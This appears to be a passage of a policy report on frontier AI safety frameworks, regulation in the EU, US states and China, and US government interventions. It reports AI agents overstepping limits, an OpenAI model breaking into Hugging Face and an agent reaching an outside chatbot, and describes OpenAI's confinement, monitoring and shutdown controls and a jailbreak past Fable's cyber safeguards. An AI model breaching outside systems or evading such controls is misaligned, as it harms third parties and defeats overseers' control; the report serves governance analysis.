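Anthropic's competitors had added similar conditions before February 2026:

- OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, would have allowed the release only of models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.
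- Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for putting development or deployment on hold if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did.
- Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the existence of an equally dangerous rival model could take it out of that category.

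The Future of Life Institute says all four companies have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. All four had joined the 2024 Seoul promise, which made no exception for what competitors did. Each company's condition may be reasonable on its own, but the combined effect is perverse because one developer's lapse can release the others from their promises.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the institute's reviewers, accuses companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates Anthropic's written policy, which still requires the company to explain why it believes a model's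 benefits justify its risks and to admit when it thinks the absolute risk is significant. The prediction that Anthropic would not let safety interfere much with business has also held up poorly so far, since the company delayed its next model in November. But the policy's two delay clauses do not seem to have compelled that decision, and Anthropic could have chosen otherwise.

### OpenAI's staged review

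OpenAI has tightened its rules since July, mainly because the old ones failed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, by Pachocki's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. Frameworks built on thresholds generally have this weakness. If a company applies its strongest safeguards only to models it already believes are dangerous, it will have neither those safeguards nor a warning when it underestimates a model.

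The new monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 percent to the computing required. OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Few of the industry's safety promises impose a burden this easy to measure, and a company short of computing power is unlikely to accept it just for show.

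In November OpenAI explained how a model now moves from research to staff use and then to public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, states that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on confinement and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has several of its strongest models continually try to break out. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. In September, monitors detected within 15 minutes that an agent was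 reaching an outside chatbot, and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The central control can shorten part of that delay, but not the time people take to decide whether to use it.

Once OpenAI's staff start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Beforehand, it tests the model's alignment, including by replaying records of real coding work to see how the model behaves. It also checks how easily people can monitor the model, because one that writes out an intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that reasons silently. For public release, OpenAI adds more tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models, and afterwards investigates misuse across accounts.

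Each of these reviews calls for something like a safety case. Stelling and colleagues write that a developer can argue in a safety case that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would prevent it from doing so, or that the model is unlikely to try. Anthropic can no longer make the first argument convincingly for biology, since its models pass most of the easy tests. OpenAI relies mostly on the second argument during research and more on the third as it gives a model wider access. Letting staff use a new model may therefore be the hardest decision, because OpenAI then loosens confinement, the safeguard it trusts most, and relies more on the model's alignment, which it cannot yet fully verify.

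OpenAI's guidelines for these documents, published in September, cover technical safeguards, how training is run, and how incidents in which a model misbehaved are investigated. OpenAI calls the guidelines initial and says it is still working on a framework to codify them, but the rule that a model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage is already in force.

OpenAI still oversees the reviews itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision, and the board's safety committee supervises. In July the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess a model's risks before broad internal use, which the staged review now requires. The institute also advised it to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which the November rules do not appear to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European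 law, covers OpenAI's released models but only some of the risks from models it uses internally.

A safety case also depends on employees being willing to say that the evidence is inadequate. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the company fired all three of them from its safety and alignment staff in a single week. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the safety case programme. The three deny being the source of a leak, and say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or to work with outside experts as they used to. Their letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, but if their former colleagues are more afraid, OpenAI's reviews have become weaker without any change to the rules.

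### What outside assessors found

The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of what the frameworks promise. It appeared in December 2025, two months before Anthropic's revision. The team scored 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

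A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. For example, if one company scores 80 on audits and 10 on setting risk limits, and another scores 20 and 50, they average 45 and 35, but a company that copied the better practice on each would average 65. The 54 percent figure is the study's most useful result because every practice behind it already exists somewhere in the industry, so companies cannot easily dismiss those practices as the wishes of outsiders who do not understand the business.

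The study found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about their most important decisions, including whether to pause. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers not listed in advance. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, while Anthropic scored 75 percent.

These scores measure documents, so a careful company with a short framework would do badly, and a careless one could improve its score by writing more. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as the subjectivity of the scoring. Their criteria come from an earlier risk management proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study, so the scores reflect SaferAI's idea of a good framework. Anthropic's revision might since have raised or lowered its score, because it weakened the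 pause commitment but added regular risk reports and some outside review of them.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C− in the area of existential safety, which covers plans for preventing an AI catastrophe.

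The institute campaigns on AI risk, and several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger safety measures. The grades are averages of the reviewers' judgements, and the institute has not published how each reviewer marked each company. A panel that worried less about extinction would probably have graded more generously. The ranking is more persuasive than the grades because it agrees at the top with SaferAI's results, which came from a very different method. The index is also slightly dated, as its evidence ends on 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's new rules.

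The companies differ too much for a single verdict on "the industry". Anthropic has a named officer for its policy and a process for employees to report breaches anonymously. The reviewers saw no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team or any procedure linking its thresholds to its release decisions. The institute advises DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai to publish a full safety framework. Critics of Anthropic's broken promise are criticising one of the few companies that had promised much. That does not excuse Anthropic, but the worst gaps may lie with companies that attract less attention.

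*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the eight commitments that the first group of them made in July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

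The researchers could score only what the companies had disclosed. A company may have scored zero on security because it protects its model weights badly, or because it protects them well and keeps the details secret from potential thieves. The low average therefore shows that the public had no way to check much of what the companies promised the White House, but it doesn't show that they break half of their promises.

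### Flexible rules for an immature science

The companies' best defence is that nobody yet knows enough to write precise rules. Aviation and nuclear power developed their standards over decades, partly by studying accidents, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. A test that looks demanding when a company writes its framework can be trivial a year later. A fixed list can also oblige a company to spend money on the wrong safeguards.

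Anthropic's early experience supports this. In October 2024 it published a review of its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. For instance, it had finished one round of testing three days late because its staff were improving the tests. It had also promised to test with a sixfold safety margin, so that a model would still be safe after a large increase in computing power, but found that nobody knew how to measure such a margin reliably. The company judged that none of the lapses had posed more than a minimal risk. It then extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Few people would want a developer to run worse tests to meet a deadline it had set before it knew how long good testing would take.

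But most of this concerns how to measure danger. A company can leave its choice of tests open and still fix in advance who makes the decision, who can veto it and what happens when the results are unclear. The 2025 rule about treating a model as over the threshold when its status was uncertain was strict and didn't require mature science. On governance, SaferAI found that the best existing practices would together earn 75 percent, while the median company scored 20 percent, the widest gap in the study. Immature science can't explain failures such as the lack of an internal audit, because governance is the area where companies can borrow most from other industries.

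Flexibility would also be easier to accept if someone outside Anthropic could reject changes to its framework. The company publishes every revision with a list of changes, which is more than many of its competitors do, and a third party checks about once a year whether it has followed its own procedures. Its board approves revisions after consulting the trust. Anthropic must show its risk reports to outside reviewers only in limited circumstances, chiefly when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Those reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they can't stop a release. Some laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This gives the promises more force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

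## What the law requires of frontier developers

California and New York have laws that hold large developers to their own frameworks. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect in January 2027. The European Union and China have their own rules, and laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection apply to AI companies as they do to any other business. The claim that frontier AI is "unregulated" is therefore false if it means that no law applies.

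Many critics make the narrower claim that no authority has to approve a dangerous model before a company trains or releases it. American and European law imposes many duties on developers to disclose information to regulators or the public, but gives officials few powers to delay, restrict or forbid what developers plan to do.

The table sets out the main regimes as of December 2026. "Operations" measure the amount of computing used to train a model.

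| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | China: generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds as California | Services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever their size |
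| **Main duties** | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each release, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Similar framework and reports, faster incident reporting, registration with the state | Security assessment and registration before launch for influential services; controls on content |
| **Start** | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2023 |
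| **Enforcer** | The European Commission's AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws, up to 5% of turnover for serious personal-data offences |
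| **Enforcement so far** | Formal requests for information since 24 August 2026 | First official summary of incidents due in 2027 | Not yet in force | Hundreds of services registered |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harm that the most advanced capabilities could cause. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model.

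Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments moved the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

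Most leading developers plan to show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and to allow a safety margin. The developer may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, assess the model again, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

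That is a promise to pause, and it contains no exception for when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have qualified similar promises in their own frameworks. The developer still chooses what counts as acceptable but must justify that choice to the AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard, but one that goes far beyond what the industry was doing.

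The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", according to TechInformed, which found no Chinese companies on the original list. Meta refused to sign any of it, and Kroet (2025) reports that the company complained that the Code restricts innovation. Meta must still comply with the EU AI Act, but has to find another way to prove that it does.

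A signatory must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

The AI Office can demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, impose fines, and request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and may use the stronger powers if those are not enough.

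The EU AI Office's publicly known enforcement so far consists of requests for information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models got into other organisations' systems. The office had found the documents the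 two companies volunteered insufficient.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. As Huxiu's commentary explains, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That could exclude the unreleased prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The Code supports a broader reading, since its signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. If the narrow reading is right, the Act does not cover the stage of development at which that attack began.

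The AI Office may also be too small for its job. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules on systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold and to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

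### California and New York

California's SB 53 makes the industry's own approach legally binding. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the internal use of its models. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

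Under SB 53, companies set their own thresholds and decide which safeguards are good enough. They can also change their promises if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic replaced its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not require it to keep the old one.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The narrow definition covers harm from an actual catastrophe, and the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model if either physically hurts someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.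 OpenAI's agents physically hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that incident would probably be reportable only if it met the criteria for deception.

Employees who work on these risks have stronger protection. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

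Legislators weakened SB 53 by amending it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made developers' assessments of internal use confidential. An earlier draft, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030.

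New York retreated further from its original bill. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced the prohibition with duties modelled closely on California's.

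The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) imposes some duties that go further than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, can write additional reporting rules. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as the company's name, owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no safety test for refusing it. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

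### China

China comes closer to licensing. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services. Officials can also order a company to suspend a service.

The assessment, however, mainly covers content. The technical standard lists 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies test their models on sampled questions. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of questions it should not answer. A model could pass with a perfect score and still help an expert build a biological weapon. The measures also exempt research and internal use, so they would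 not cover an internal test like OpenAI's.

China's experience is still relevant to the American debate because its AI industry has grown quickly while having to get approval before launch. That is evidence against the claim that any such requirement would stop an industry from competing. It is weaker evidence about how much an approval requirement for catastrophic risk would burden developers, because checking a chatbot's answers about politics is much easier than establishing that a model can't be misused to start a pandemic.

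### If a model crosses a threshold before release

Suppose an American developer with $50 billion in annual revenue plans to release a model in Europe and California in six weeks. It has signed the Code and trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A test then shows that the model has crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons, but the classifiers that should block dangerous answers are not ready.

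The Code doesn't allow the company to proceed until it has judged the risk acceptable, so the company would have to finish the classifiers and reassess the model. SB 53 only requires the company to follow its own framework. OpenAI, for example, would have to keep its promise to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks first, and the attorney general would have to show in court that OpenAI had failed to meet its own vague standard. A company whose framework lets executives weigh a model's benefits against its dangers could probably release the model lawfully.

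Neither regime makes the company report the test result immediately. The company should have notified the Commission during training, within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the 10²⁵ threshold. Its detailed report on the model's risks is due only by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) after release, as long as an interim version explains why the company is going ahead.

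California would receive even less information. The result is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. If the company's own staff are using the model, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. That summary might not cover a danger that comes from future customers.

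The public would learn more under Californian law than under European law. When the company releases the model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and to state how far outside evaluators took part. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published. The Code requires a public summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. If the company shelves the model, neither regime requires it to tell the public what it found.

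California cannot use SB 53 to stop a developer from releasing a model. The attorney general can sue for a penalty afterwards, but the act provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. The EU can do more. Its AI Office can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for refusing. But the developer needs no approval to launch, and it is uncertain what authority the office has over a model that is not yet on the market. The office's powers are therefore most useful after release, unless the developer has published the model's weights.

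In this case, early prevention depends on someone inside the company being willing to speak. A member of the safety team could alert California's attorney general before the launch, or use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The AI Office could then demand information in time to affect the decision.

### What a fine would cost

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which the developer in this example takes in about every ten and a half minutes. New York's maximum for a repeated violation equals about half an hour of revenue. The EU's maximum is the higher of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For this developer, that would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. California would have to prove 1,500 violations, each at the maximum, to reach the same sum. The gap is wider for Google's parent company, Alphabet,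 which had revenue of $350 billion in 2024. Its maximum EU fine would be $10.5 billion, while California's would still be $1 million per violation, or 90 seconds of Alphabet's revenue.

Whether such fines deter a developer depends on how much a delay would cost. Suppose that holding the model back would lose the developer 1 percent of a year's revenue, or $500 million. Even a certain fine of $1 million in California would hardly affect a purely financial decision. The maximum European fine would outweigh the cost of the delay if the company thought its chance of having to pay was above one in three. A company that has seen the AI Office send only questions would probably put the chance much lower.

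A company that breaks these laws risks more than a fine. A court finding that it had lied about its safety work would damage its standing with customers, recruits and investors, and a recall in Europe could cost more than any fine. SB 53's fines also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. For one that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue, a hundred times the share that the larger developer would pay.

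### Too weak or too heavy

Critics say that laws like SB 53 leave dangerous decisions to the companies that profit from them. California's legislators partly acknowledged this in the act, writing that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care". Huxiu's commentary concludes from the Hugging Face attack that a company's review of its own conduct cannot replace legal accountability. In Europe, critics are less concerned with the text of the law than with whether officials will enforce it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging European leaders in November to support full enforcement.

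Supporters of disclosure reply, much as the companies do about their frameworks, that the science is too young for detailed rules. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing a technology of great economic and scientific importance. But an official with the power to stop a release would not need detailed rules to judge each case on its evidence, as company executives do now. Disclosure is also slow to produce evidence that outsiders can use. California's first official summary of incidents is due a year after the law took effect, and the state will omit identifying details.

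Deregulators think even these duties are too burdensome, partly because each state may write different rules, which companies would have to follow all at once. This argument is currently weak for frontier developers, since New York copied most of California's law and a company can meet both states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The direct burden on the largest companies also looks modest. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and in July 2026 OpenAI described how its existing safety work fitted the European Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

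But if compliance is easy because the leading companies were already doing most of what the law requires, the law has probably not changed their behaviour much. Its main effect on them is to make it harder for them to quietly drop those practices. It may matter more for companies with worse records, which had no published framework before the law.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, though the federal government has intervened in particular cases through an executive order in June 2026 and an export-control order. For two years, much of the federal debate has been about whether to override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

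President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing an order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can tell agencies to sue a state but cannot repeal the state's law. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

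The most ambitious proposal in Congress came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the bill, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By mid-September it was competing with dozens of other AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

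None of these efforts has overridden California's or New York's law. A federal statute could easily do so, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Amodei's legislative outline would avoid most of that conflict by letting states go beyond the federal rules. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would suspend state laws like SB 53 but require the independent audits that California dropped from its own law. Critics who consider disclosure too weak might accept that trade if the auditors could block a release, but they would gain much less if the auditors could only write reports.

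## How the US government has intervened case by case

Federal officials have acted against particular models and companies without a general law from Congress. They have tested models with developers' consent, persuaded companies to sign a safety pledge and, in June 2026, used trade law to force two of Anthropic's models offline. State officials and campaigners have gone to court under consumer protection and nuisance laws much older than the technology.

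### Testing by invitation

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, but kept the testing agreements and extended them in May 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

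Government testers may know things about weapons and attacks that a private company does not, so they can catch dangers the company's staff would miss. But CAISI cannot block a model's release. A developer that disagrees with its findings can release the model anyway, and no federal law requires developers to submit models for testing.

### The June executive order

President Trump built on this voluntary approach on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a process for models with advanced cyber abilities:

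1. Agencies develop classified tests of those abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

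The 30 days end at the first release to partners, not at the public launch, so officials could examine a model before any outside company used it. Every step is optional for the developer. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Trump had almost signed a stricter version. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Trump worried that the draft would stifle innovation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive difference was that the earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access.

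The order's tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review. Because the threshold is secret, the government can widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Some of the tests should stay secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that is not a reason to keep the rules of the process secret too.

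The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and officials briefed several companies on 4 August. Semafor reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. Companies outside the briefing therefore had to decide whether to join the scheme without being able to read it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates told Trump on 9 September that the framework "must be public".

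### How Fable and Mythos went offline

Ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any licensing regime, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after it had released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its less powerful models stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

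Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

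Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

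Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, although an abandoned rule from January 2025 would have covered model weights. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the person does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Users of Fable receive its answers without obtaining the model. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. A risk involving Chinese or Russian intelligence is also an odd basis for cutting off a user in Canada.

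The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said officials told it they had acted after learning of a jailbreak that got around Fable's cyber safeguards. According to public reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had alerted senior officials.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and worked in only one instance. It believed the same technique could draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. The company wrote that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the frontier. The objection is strong because Anthropic had already said that preventing jailbreaks altogether was probably impossible. If so, a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would ban every model with dangerous abilities, however well protected.

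Officials could reasonably have replied that even a narrow jailbreak matters when the model is unusually powerful. Anthropic had spent two months explaining why it would not give the public unrestricted access to Mythos. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, told the company's defenders that if you describe your product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Whether the danger justified a recall depends on what the jailbreak could do, and neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to judge.

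Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this action met none of those standards.

Some people suspected that the June letter came from a grudge against Anthropic. In February, after the company refused the Defense Department's terms, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, could not tell whether the letter was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme hawkishness. The history makes the suspicion understandable but does not prove it. Officials had a plausible security concern, and they soon asked another developer for restraint too.

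The government lifted the controls in stages. In a second letter, on 26 June, it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it made no exemption for Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the model than if they thought it too dangerous for anyone to use. On 30 June the department ended the controls altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

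The controls lasted 18 days. Their end does not by itself show whether Anthropic repaired the flaw or officials decided it mattered less than they first thought. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. With the letter gone, a court had little left to overturn, so the legal theory behind the letter may go untested until the government uses that theory again.

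### What a request can do

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, another developer announced a new generation of models. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but the timing fits OpenAI and its GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer said it had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners". It had told officials who those partners were. It called this a "short-term step" and expected wider release within weeks.

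This developer gave officials early access and a say in the launch without a licence requirement or formal order, and before the framework for doing so existed. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers, and this case clearly carries that risk. Two weeks earlier, officials had taken a competitor's two newest models off the market in an evening, so a company has reason to think hard before refusing even an informal request.

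The result may still have been good for safety. A staged release gives defenders time to repair their systems, as Anthropic's did in April, and this one disrupted customers far less than a recall would have. But an informal request is even harder to scrutinise than an is-informed letter. Anthropic's customer could ask a judge to examine Lutnick's legal grounds for the letter, but when a company agrees to an informal request, there is almost nothing to challenge.

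### The White House Accord

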